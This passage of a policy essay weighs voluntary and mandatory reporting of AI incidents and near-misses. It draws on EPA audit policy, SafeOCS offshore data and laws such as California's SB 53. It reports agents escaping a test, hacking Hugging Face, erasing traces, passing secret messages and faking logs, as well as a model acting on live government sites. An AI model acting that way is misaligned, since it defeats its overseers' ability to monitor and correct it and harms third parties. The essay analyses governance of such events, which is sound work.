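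Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why people fail to own up. Confessing may not reduce the punishment enough. Some people underestimate the risk of punishment or do not realise that they have done anything reportable, and others know that detection is unlikely. The last reason applies to a developer with a near-miss in its logs, but ignorance may matter too, because a company cannot report what its own staff have missed. According to Carson, the agents in OpenAI's escape tried to erase traces of their actions so that the company's engineers would not find out.

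Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, built this problem into a model of two firms whose computer systems can infect each other. The law requires both to report security breaches. Reporting carries a disclosure cost, which covers paperwork and damage to reputation. If a firm hides a breach and an audit finds it, the firm pays the disclosure cost plus a sanction. It therefore reports only if

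chance of an audit ≥ disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + sanction)

If the disclosure cost is a fifth of the sanction, the chance of an audit must be at least one in six for a firm to report. If the two are equal, the chance must be at least one in two. These thresholds follow from the decision rule above when a report is certain to become known and *b* and *c* are zero. The developer with $100 million to lose and a $20 million penalty for concealment would report only if the chance of discovery were at least 83%.

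If disclosure costs nothing, firms in the model report without any audits. This fits the view that firms will report if reporting is safe, though in the model it must be completely safe. Audits cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so careless firms are sanctioned along with dishonest ones. Laube and Böhme conclude that a reporting duty backed by audits reduces total costs only under favourable conditions, such as cheap disclosure and firms whose security depends heavily on one another. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a companion model in which firms under such a duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

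The first model gives each firm a reason to free-ride, because its report can help the authority protect the other firm but doesn't make the reporting firm any safer. Laube and Böhme also summarise earlier work on firms that share security information voluntarily. In a model by Gordon and colleagues, shared information makes each firm's security spending go further, so firms spend less, and some may free-ride on what others contribute. Gal-Or and Ghose were more hopeful. In their model, sharing has indirect costs but can increase demand for a firm's products, and sharing and security spending can reinforce each other. The two models in effect differ over the size of *b*, which is much larger if customers reward firms that share.

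### What polluters disclosed

Environmental law offers evidence about real companies. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy, under which it can reduce or waive penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. According to Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), a company must find the violation through its own voluntary checks, tell the EPA in writing within 21 days and usually correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. The EPA can inspect and fine companies, so these disclosures show what a promise of leniency achieves when the agency making it can also punish.

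*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), an earlier version of the same work, reviewed studies of who disclosed and concluded that companies are most likely to disclose when they fear being caught. Short and Toffel had found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when an EPA programme had singled them out for closer attention. In one such programme, the EPA wrote to small steel mills inviting them to fix any compliance problems before it increased inspections. Stretesky and Gabriel found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. In terms of the rule, the EPA had raised *q*, or at least the companies' estimate of it.

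*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found the opposite. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that the EPA caught breaking environmental law in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, and concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage it. But the comparison group may hide the effect. EPA records show that its members came from a random sample of companies with civil or administrative cases against them, so all of them had already attracted the agency's attention and none had kept its violation secret. The study can therefore show how companies that disclose violations differ from those that get caught, but it reveals little about companies that stay silent and are never caught.

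The evidence on what companies disclosed is more consistent and favours the sceptics. The 551 companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose reporting violations, such as a missing form, than illegal emissions or permit breaches. In 2008 the EPA acknowledged that many disclosures concerned minor paperwork problems, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, although a few serious cases had led to multimillion-dollar fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that companies withheld significant violations because the policy was a "bad deal" for them. Part of the explanation must be that the policy offers no leniency for violations that caused serious harm. A near-miss body would not have that problem, since its reports concern events that did no harm.

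Companies that did disclose seem to have behaved better afterwards. In the 2008 version of their paper, Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that disclosed with similar facilities that did not, in a sample of 19,986. They matched facilities by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years, and counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from ruptured tanks. After disclosure, the expected number of releases fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities, a drop of about 0.35 a year from an earlier average of 1.7.

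The improvement came from facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with past violations, releases fell by 7%, too little to distinguish from chance. Inspectors visited disclosing facilities 17% less often, but did not detectably reduce visits to those with poor records. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports that disclosers also improved their compliance with the law.

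These results count against the idea that voluntary disclosure is only for show. But the evidence is limited because the figures for toxic releases come from the facilities' own reports to a federal register, so a facility that became less careful about recording spills would appear to have improved. Even if the improvement is real, disclosures are most informative about companies that were already behaving well.

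### What could tip a company towards reporting

Sceptics can overstate their case by treating the rule's terms as fixed. Kolt and colleagues propose several changes. Removing the developer's name from reports shared with other companies would lower *r*, though they admit that the tests described in a report may identify the developer. A safe harbour would remove the lawsuits from *L*. Under their reciprocity rule, developers that contribute nothing would receive nothing, which is stricter than the rule Croxton and colleagues suggested.

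Reciprocity raises *b*, which in the third row of the table would have to rise from $0.2 million to more than $1.3 million before the company reported. Access to rivals' reports could well be worth that much to a developer. But a company that has already earned access by reporting minor cases gets no more access by reporting its worst one, so reciprocity is more likely to persuade companies to join than to report serious events.

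Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. A company that hid an event would risk losing the rest of its deposit, which raises *P*. But *P* matters only if someone discovers the concealment. If *q* is 1%, the penalty in the example would have to rise from $20 million to more than $130 million to change the decision.

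Reputation can work in favour of reporting as well as against it. Toffel and Short treat disclosure as a believable signal that a company can be trusted, because admitting a violation is risky. If customers or regulators reward disclosure, *b* rises. A company that has already reported may also be forgiven more readily if the event comes out later, which makes the loss smaller. But the reward is uncertain even where a regulator is watching. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed, while another said he would be more suspicious.

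Pressure from other companies may do more than the threat of punishment. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which had voluntarily corrected their published earnings. Companies were more likely to do this in response to informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do it in response to formal sanctions. This counts against the view that only compulsion works. However, those corrections were public. If a body keeps near-miss reports confidential, firms can't get credit for reporting unless it publishes a list of participants, and joining such a list takes so little effort that it would be a weak signal.

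Insurance could change the calculation more directly. Suppose an insurer paid 80% of the losses from any event that a developer had reported promptly, and nothing for events it had concealed. The developer would then lose $20 million instead of $100 million if a report leaked. In the third row, reporting would cost $0.9 million, less than the $1.4 million for silence. An insurer could also offer a lower premium to companies that report, which would raise *b*. But much of *L* may consist of lost trust and tighter regulation, which an insurer may be unwilling to cover.

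The remaining reply is that a company may fear a disaster at a rival almost as much as one of its own, a fear that also lies behind peer review in the nuclear industry. A serious accident at any AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them. Laube and Böhme describe a model by Hausken in which firms share more as they depend more on one another's security, and share nothing if they do not depend on it at all. Suppose an accident anywhere in the industry would cost the developer $1 billion. A report that lowered the chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $2 million to it, making reporting cheaper than silence in the third row. If the report lowered the chance by only 0.1 points, it would be worth $1 million, and silence would be slightly cheaper, at $2.4 million against $2.5 million for reporting. If five developers faced the same loss, that report would be worth $5 million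 to them together, but the company deciding whether to send it would count only its own $1 million.

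## The view that voluntary reports need a legal duty behind them

Some people who study incident reporting agree with the sceptics that a company is unlikely to volunteer its most serious incidents, so they want the law to require those reports. But they think near-misses should go to a body that cannot punish, because near-misses are more numerous and companies may describe them more frankly in confidence.

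### The case for two channels

Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both learning and accountability may need several systems with one goal each, because the two goals call for conflicting designs. After a grave incident, the authorities may have to act within hours, so they need a prompt report that names the company. A near-miss is usually not an emergency. Others need a frank account of what went wrong, and a company is more likely to give one if nobody can use it as evidence.

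In the industries that Wei and Heim examined, legal duties generally cover severe harm, while systems for near-misses tend to be voluntary. Airlines, for example, must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and pilots can report near-misses voluntarily to ASRS. Because ASRS does not protect reports of accidents, a pilot cannot use it to avoid the mandatory system.

Proposals to do the same for AI date back to at least 2024. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) drew on reporting systems in other industries and recommended a mix of mandatory, voluntary and public reports. The same year, Kolt and colleagues described two ways to set up their scheme. In one, developers would join voluntarily and pay the returnable deposit described earlier. In the other, a government would build reporting into wider rules, such as the EU AI Act or the US executive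 order on AI then in force, and would shield companies from legal liability arising from their reports. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

California took up the idea next. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers, and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events as part of an approach later known as "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the power to check (Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

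A duty limited to grave incidents would not cover the blocked login, but it could help indirectly. A company that must report a grave incident within days needs staff who can work out what happened from the logs, and the same staff could write up near-misses at little extra cost. This would lower *c*, the cost of preparing a report in the previous section's rule. But *c* is a small part of the problem. In the last row of that section's table, reporting cost $2.5 million and silence $1.4 million, and reporting would still cost $2 million with *c* at zero.

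### The duties on AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring frontier developers to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union also requires reports, and the White House has demanded them without making a rule. The table compares four of these as they stood in December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act | White House demand |
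|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Announced in October 2026, with no law behind it |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Much the same as California's | "Serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Incidents involving a company's models, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
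| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Immediately |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal officials, who are still designing the process |
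| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated |
| Does a blocked login count? | No | No | No | Not stated |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's single reporting deadline with the tiered ones used elsewhere. The EU's tiers come from a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

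California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so it puts no pressure on a company to search its logs. Discovery can come long after the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July and that the company detected only in late September.

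SB 53, as published on the legal database CounselStack, requires only that the first report give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later, which fits Wei and Heim's suggestion that a duty should require a quick notice first and the findings of an investigation afterwards.

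SB 53 also exempts the reports from public-records requests. But the Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing any risk to trade secrets and security. The attorney general also enforces the law and, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes, can seek penalties for failing to report. A developer therefore cannot treat the office as NASA's equivalent. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect confidential information, but the Commission both receives the reports and can impose fines.

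The White House made its demand after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications on a live State Department website. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The leaders of the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord that AI companies had signed with the president was also nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

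*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a federal bill called FRONTIER that would require incident reports and independent audits, and would override state law in three areas. Internationally, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

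A developer could owe reports on one event to several authorities with different deadlines. Cybersecurity already has this problem. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 US agencies. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own rules, which a developer may then choose to follow instead. A developer that makes this choice violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. If the office designated guidance that covered near-misses, as the NIST, NSA and CISA practices do, a voluntary document could become binding on the companies that chose to follow it.

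Even if the laws did cover near-misses, the EU's maximum penalty would give a company a much stronger reason to report than California's. The earlier example assumed a 1% chance that outsiders would discover the event and an invented penalty of $20 million. With California's maximum of $1 million instead, the penalty adds only $10,000 to the expected cost of silence, which comes to about $1.2 million, still less than half the cost of reporting. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, which adds $6 million to the expected cost of silence and makes reporting much cheaper than silence.

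SB 53 increases the penalty for hiding an incident but does little to increase the chance of detection, which matters as much as the fine. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

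### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. The breach drew national attention, but California did not consider it reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later told the site that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

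The law's definition explains the result. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
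3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three do not apply. The fourth comes closest, because the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. That exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But the state would also have had to find that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

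The threshold was partly the result of bargaining. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's sponsors met opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowing several definitions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends a limited law because it builds rules around demonstrated risks and leaves companies room to experiment. That defence is weaker now that an agent has escaped a test and broken into another company, because this is a demonstrated risk and SB 53 did not require a report of it.

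It is also unclear how the law works in practice for the events it does cover. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A lack of reports could mean that no event reached the threshold or that companies ignored the duty, and the state has no routine way to tell which.

Twelve days after the hearing, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 amended "to expand safeguards". OpenAI had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company gave up little by making the request after such a public failure. Still, a developer can sincerely want a legal duty because it would bind its rivals too. Kolt and colleagues had named the lack of assurance that rivals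 would also report as one thing that keeps developers from reporting.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI. This does not show that the breach was a "serious incident" under the AI Act, since a company can notify a regulator out of caution. The EU rules also did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

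### Making near-miss reports mandatory

Kara's brief would go further than the two-channel plan. It makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that investigators can tell whose agent did something.
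5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

The second recommendation responds to the Hugging Face breach. The fourth and fifth would make concealment riskier, because outsiders are more likely to discover an unreported event if a victim can trace an agent to its developer and the developer has had to keep the logs. The seventh addresses the failure near Reagan airport, where the FAA had the warnings but did not act on them.

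A duty to report near-misses can coexist with a safe harbour if the law punishes companies for hiding near-misses but not for having them. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the safety literature that self-reported near-misses should go unpunished because they did no harm. The safe harbour would work differently from the FAA's waiver in aviation, which rewards a pilot for filing at all. Where filing is compulsory, a safe harbour can reward only speed and frankness, and an official would have to judge whether a report was frank.

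Defining a near-miss would be harder than defining a death or an injury. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm a reporting system with reports of little use. A company running thousands of agents, for example, might have to report many blocked requests. A vaguer test, such as whether the event created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of an incident, would reduce the number of reports but again leave the company to decide what to report.

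Violations would also be hard to detect. None of the seven recommendations includes routine inspection of developers' logs, and the independent investigations would start only once somebody knew about a serious event. A developer could therefore hide the blocked login with little chance of discovery. As in Laube and Böhme's model of security breaches, a duty leads companies to report only if the chance of an audit is high enough. Making near-miss reports mandatory would most clearly affect companies that want to obey the law but are unsure what it requires.

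### Whether a duty makes companies less candid

The main objection to a legal duty is that companies would hand reporting to their lawyers. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that must report therefore has a strong reason to give only the required facts.

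Several US states require companies to report data breaches but used to exempt encrypted data. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Wei and Heim also cite Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who found that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that incident reports will be used against them in court. This would damage voluntary reporting too, because firms would have fewer records to share.

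The White House seems to have reached a similar conclusion about threats. Anthropic had itself reported the visa applications to the government, and the task force responded in October by publicly warning the whole industry. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that by mid-November the task force was advising federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months, because existing standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information. A memo dated 7 December asks agencies to encourage voluntary reports of cyber incidents that companies have no legal obligation to disclose. Companies would still be responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*. The change shows what officials believed, but not whether the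 October warning had stopped any company from reporting.

Legal duties do produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers of medical devices, who are legally required to report, send about 90% of the reports in the main US database of problems with drugs and devices. Kesari's study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care once they had to disclose breaches. Both findings support a duty to report grave incidents, but they don't show whether the same companies became more or less willing to discuss their near-misses.

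American railways offer a closer test. The federal railway regulator set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim treat this as a warning that AI developers may not join a voluntary system either. It also casts doubt on the two-channel plan, because railways already had a legal duty to report accidents, and that duty evidently did not bring most of them into the voluntary system. The count includes many small companies, so the system may have covered more than 3% of railway workers, but it is hard to call it a success.

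AI may differ from aviation in what the regulator can waive. A pilot who strays into controlled airspace reports it to ASRS to get the FAA's waiver of penalties, not because she has a duty to report accidents. A duty to report only grave AI incidents leaves the regulator no penalty to waive for a blocked login, so a company has no similar reason to report one. This is an argument for Kara's version, in which hiding a near-miss would itself be an offence, or for some other rule about near-misses that a regulator could agree not to enforce.

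Either version has to settle what happens to a report sent to the wrong channel. Suppose a developer tells the confidential body that its agent logged in to a customer's database and left without changing anything, but the attorney general considers this a reportable incident. If the attorney general can use the confidential report to prove that the company broke the law, companies will leave out doubtful cases. If not, a company could protect itself by describing a serious incident as a near-miss. NASA's screening of reports for accidents works because a crash is easy to recognise. An AI body could also screen reports and give companies a few days to refile without penalty, but it would need a much clearer distinction between a near-miss and an incident than any AI law or guidance yet provides.

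## Whether companies report as readily as individual employees

A pilot can report to NASA without asking her airline. She mainly has her own licence to protect, and the FAA can promise not to act against it. The AI proposals expect companies to report. Before a developer sends a report, its engineers, lawyers and executives may all have a say, and they have the company's revenue, valuation and legal position to protect. A regulator's promise not to punish the company would not protect it from losing customers.

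Aviation relies heavily on individuals for voluntary reports. Wei and Heim count at least eight FAA programmes for employees, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers, technicians and the FAA's own staff. NASA's confidential close-call system for railways, C3RS, depended on companies signing up, and few did.

Companies could in some respects make better reporters than individual employees. A company has the records, knows what it repaired afterwards and can send several years of events at once, whereas a pilot knows mainly what she saw from the cockpit. Offshore oil and gas provides the closest test of whether companies will report to a body like the one proposed for AI.

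### An offshore programme modelled on aviation

In 2010 a blowout at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and spilled an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. Near-miss reporting was a key recommendation after the disaster, according to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2017), which regulates offshore safety. BSEE sponsored a confidential system, SafeOCS (Safe Outer Continental Shelf), modelled on aviation's near-miss programmes. It opened in May 2015.

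BSEE pays for the system but does not receive the reports. They go to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a statistical agency in another department, which has no power over oil companies. Collia and Pittman (2018), in *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program*, list the protections that a federal confidentiality law gives to whatever companies send:

- Only the statistics bureau sees the raw reports. BSEE gets the combined results when the public does.
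- Nobody can obtain a report by subpoena or through a freedom of information request.
- No agency can use a report in an enforcement action.
- A bureau employee or contractor who releases identifiable data commits a felony, with a penalty of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

These protections cover the report, but they do not waive the penalty for a violation that a BSEE inspector finds independently, whereas the FAA's waiver does so for a pilot whose violation the FAA finds independently. Even so, they go well beyond anything in the draft for SAFE, the proposed AI exchange. If legal protection were all that companies wanted, they should have quickly sent SafeOCS many reports.

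### How the companies came to join

Eighteen months after the launch, Gentile (2016) reported for S&P Global that the near-miss reporting programme had stalled. Doug Morris, a senior BSEE official, described a "lukewarm response". A couple of larger companies had promised verbally to take part. Morris said most companies already collected near-misses for their own use but did not share them across the industry, and some still doubted that the government would protect their reports.

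Participation then rose steeply. BSEE (2018) put it at 59% but did not say what that was a percentage of. The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Industry Safety Data Program for the Oil and Gas Industry* (2019) and the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023).

| Date | Participation | Source |
|---|---|---|
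| Before BSEE's recruitment drive | 3%, or operators with 4% of oil production | BSEE; Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| July 2018 | 59% | BSEE |
| 2019 | Operators with more than 80% of oil production | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| May 2022 | 22 companies, including 16 operators with about 92% of Gulf production in 2020 and 87% in 2021 | National Academies |

The confidentiality law dates from 2002 and covered SafeOCS from its first day, and the statistics bureau never had any power to punish. Both features were in place when almost nobody joined, so they cannot explain the rise that followed. They may still have been necessary. The nine companies in the first phase of the near-miss programme told the bureau that the law met their legal concerns only in combination with an agreement each company signed with it.

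Those agreements were one of several changes. In April 2016 BSEE held a two-day summit with the Society of Petroleum Engineers, where companies such as Shell and BP discussed what data to collect and how to keep it confidential. The nine companies in the first phase then helped choose the data and commented on the draft report before publication. BSEE also began to let operators use SafeOCS to submit the equipment failure reports required by law. Morris hoped that companies would get used to the system this way and then trust it with near-misses.

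BSEE's leaders also pressed the heads of the oil companies to join. In a foreword to the statistics bureau's report, Scott Angelle, then BSEE's director, credited the increase to this campaign. His explanation is plausible, although he had an interest in giving it. BSEE inspects these companies' platforms, and in March 2018 it began extra inspections of the operations it considered riskiest. An executive might well want to be on good terms with the agency that decides which operations get them. The changes overlapped, so nobody can separate the effect of the regulator's pressure from that of the agreements or the companies' role in the design.

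ASRS began in a similar way. In both industries, companies or their representatives helped shape the system before it grew, and a regulator backed a collector that could not punish. SAFE has the industry's involvement but no regulator asking developers to join. If the offshore experience applies to AI, an official who already supervises AI developers might raise participation more by phoning their chief executives than by strengthening the promise of confidentiality.

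### Which companies joined and what they sent

By 2022, the 16 companies participating in SafeOCS produced around nine-tenths of the industry's oil and gas, but they were only about two-fifths of the roughly 39 operators that the National Academies counted with producing leases at the end of 2021. Most of the operators that did not participate must have been small.

Small operators may have more to report. They tend to work in shallower water with older equipment, and audits of their safety management found an average of 11 deficiencies, compared with 5 for deepwater operators. The industry's own Center for Offshore Safety collects incident data from its members. They accounted for 78% of offshore activity in 2024, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, but the company with by far the most violations that year was not a member. Similarly, in environmental disclosure, the clearest improvements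 came from facilities with clean records.

Coverage by size still has some value, because a blowout in deep water could do far more damage than one at an old shallow well. Similarly, if a few AI developers trained the most dangerous models, a body that recruited all of them would cover most of the risk it was set up for, even if dozens of smaller companies stayed away. But the offshore figures show that participation can be high even when the worst performer is absent.

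In the first phase, the nine companies sent records of 8,631 events from 2014 to 2017, an average of about 240 per company per year. Six of the companies were operators, two were drilling companies and one provided services. The records included near-misses and "stop work" events, in which someone halts a job that looks unsafe. They also included injuries and other events that the companies already had to report to BSEE, so not all 8,631 were voluntary near-miss reports.

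How the data is collected matters more for AI than the total. ASRS receives a separate report for each event, and SAFE would too. Companies in SafeOCS committed to share their complete incident databases, which the statistics bureau converts to a common format. A company's main decision is therefore whether to join, rather than whether to report each embarrassing event. To withhold its worst case, it would have to delete the record or never create it, and more of its staff would probably know than if it had just not filed a report.

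Each company's agreement limits which types of event it sends and for which dates. The bureau had to encourage participants to fill in all the agreed fields and to give more detail about causes, which suggests that many records were incomplete. Each company's database also contains only what its staff chose to write down. An AI developer could similarly agree to send its internal record of agents' blocked actions every month, but it would still decide what its monitoring software recorded.

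It is hard to say what the industry has learned from the data. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) describes SafeOCS as considerable progress but calls for more complete voluntary reporting before anyone uses the data to judge the industry's risk. The programme had no measure of exposure, such as hours worked, so it could not calculate whether near-misses were becoming more or less frequent. No one has estimated what share of the participants' near-misses it receives.

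By April 2023, SafeOCS had also stopped updating its public chart of near-misses because readers might work out which companies had supplied the data. It was looking for new participants to make the companies harder to identify. The first companies to join any such system are the easiest to identify, so joining is riskiest when the system most needs members. SafeOCS had this problem with about 22 companies, and there are fewer frontier AI developers than that.

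SafeOCS was still recruiting for the near-miss programme at industry conferences in 2024. The programme remains voluntary, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics is asking for approval to continue it, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities*.

### What the same industry reports under a legal duty

SafeOCS also receives mandatory reports from operators about failures of certain safety valves, which shut off the flow of oil or gas in an emergency, and of blowout preventers, which seal a well if it goes out of control. Most of these failures hurt nobody, and crews usually find them during maintenance or testing, so they are similar to near-misses. The confidentiality law covers these reports too.

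The statistics bureau estimated how many valve failures went unreported by checking other sources, including citations from BSEE inspectors. Operators reported 225 failures in 2019 and 101 in 2020. The bureau estimated that they had left out almost 35% of failures in the first year and more than 41% in the second, even though the law required them to report and their reports had strong confidentiality protection.

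These figures partly support both sides. Sceptics can point out that at least a third of the failures went unreported even though the law required the reports, but supporters of legal duties can reply that getting about 60% of blocked logins at an AI developer reported would be an excellent result. The figures also do not show why operators failed to report. Most of the known failures were on low-production wells in shallow water, and the data would not distinguish a small company that overlooked a form from one that hid a broken valve.

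Operators reported blowout preventer failures at very uneven rates. In 2017, the first full year of the requirement, 18 of the 25 operators in the Gulf reported 1,129 failures, according to SafeOCS. Four operators submitted 81.8% of the reports but had started only 32.7% of the new wells. The other 14 submitted 18.2% of the reports and had started 57.5% of the new wells. Per new well, the top four reported about eight times as many failures as the other 14.

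Part of that difference must be real, because seabed preventers are more complicated than surface ones and accounted for more than nine in ten reports. The seven operators that reported nothing had started fewer than 10% of the wells and may have had little to report. But a ratio of eight to one is large enough to suggest that some companies looked harder for failures or defined them more broadly. Anyone who judged the companies by these totals would conclude that the most conscientious reporters had the worst equipment. AI developers will worry about being misjudged in the same way if a receiving body, or a newspaper that obtains its data, compares how many near-misses each of them reported.

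Companies also complied less fully with the more demanding parts of the duty. SafeOCS expected a detailed analysis of the cause whenever a failure forced an operator to pull the preventer up unexpectedly. In 2017, operators sent only 12 of the 18 components involved ashore for further analysis, which matters more for learning than the initial notice.

The bureau could estimate how many valve reports were missing only because inspectors visit platforms and write down what they find. No comparable outside record exists for a developer's internal tests, so if developers had to report blocked logins, they might report 60% of them or 6%, and the authorities could not tell which.

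### Whether AI employees could report instead

An AI body might bypass the company's decision about whether to report by taking reports directly from employees. An engineer or security analyst will usually have read the log of a blocked login, for example. That person does not bear the company's legal risk and may care a great deal about preventing the next event.

When SafeOCS opened, it accepted near-miss reports from individual offshore workers as well as companies, according to BSEE. By July 2018, Collia and Pittman wrote, only companies were reporting, and they were reporting events that regulations required them to report. The two officials did not explain why workers were not reporting. Workers may not have known about the system, or they may have feared that on a platform with a small crew, their employer could guess who had reported an event.

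Pilots file reports partly to protect their licences, a reason that offshore workers and AI engineers don't share. An AI engineer needs no licence, and no regulator will fine her because an agent tried a stolen password. She could lose her job, though, and only her employer can promise to protect it. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity from the FAA because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. But if only six people at an AI developer saw the log, anyone who knows that can narrow the source of an anonymous report to those six.

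In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The firings gave employees at OpenAI and other developers a reason to think about whether to report. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe the violations in more detail (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

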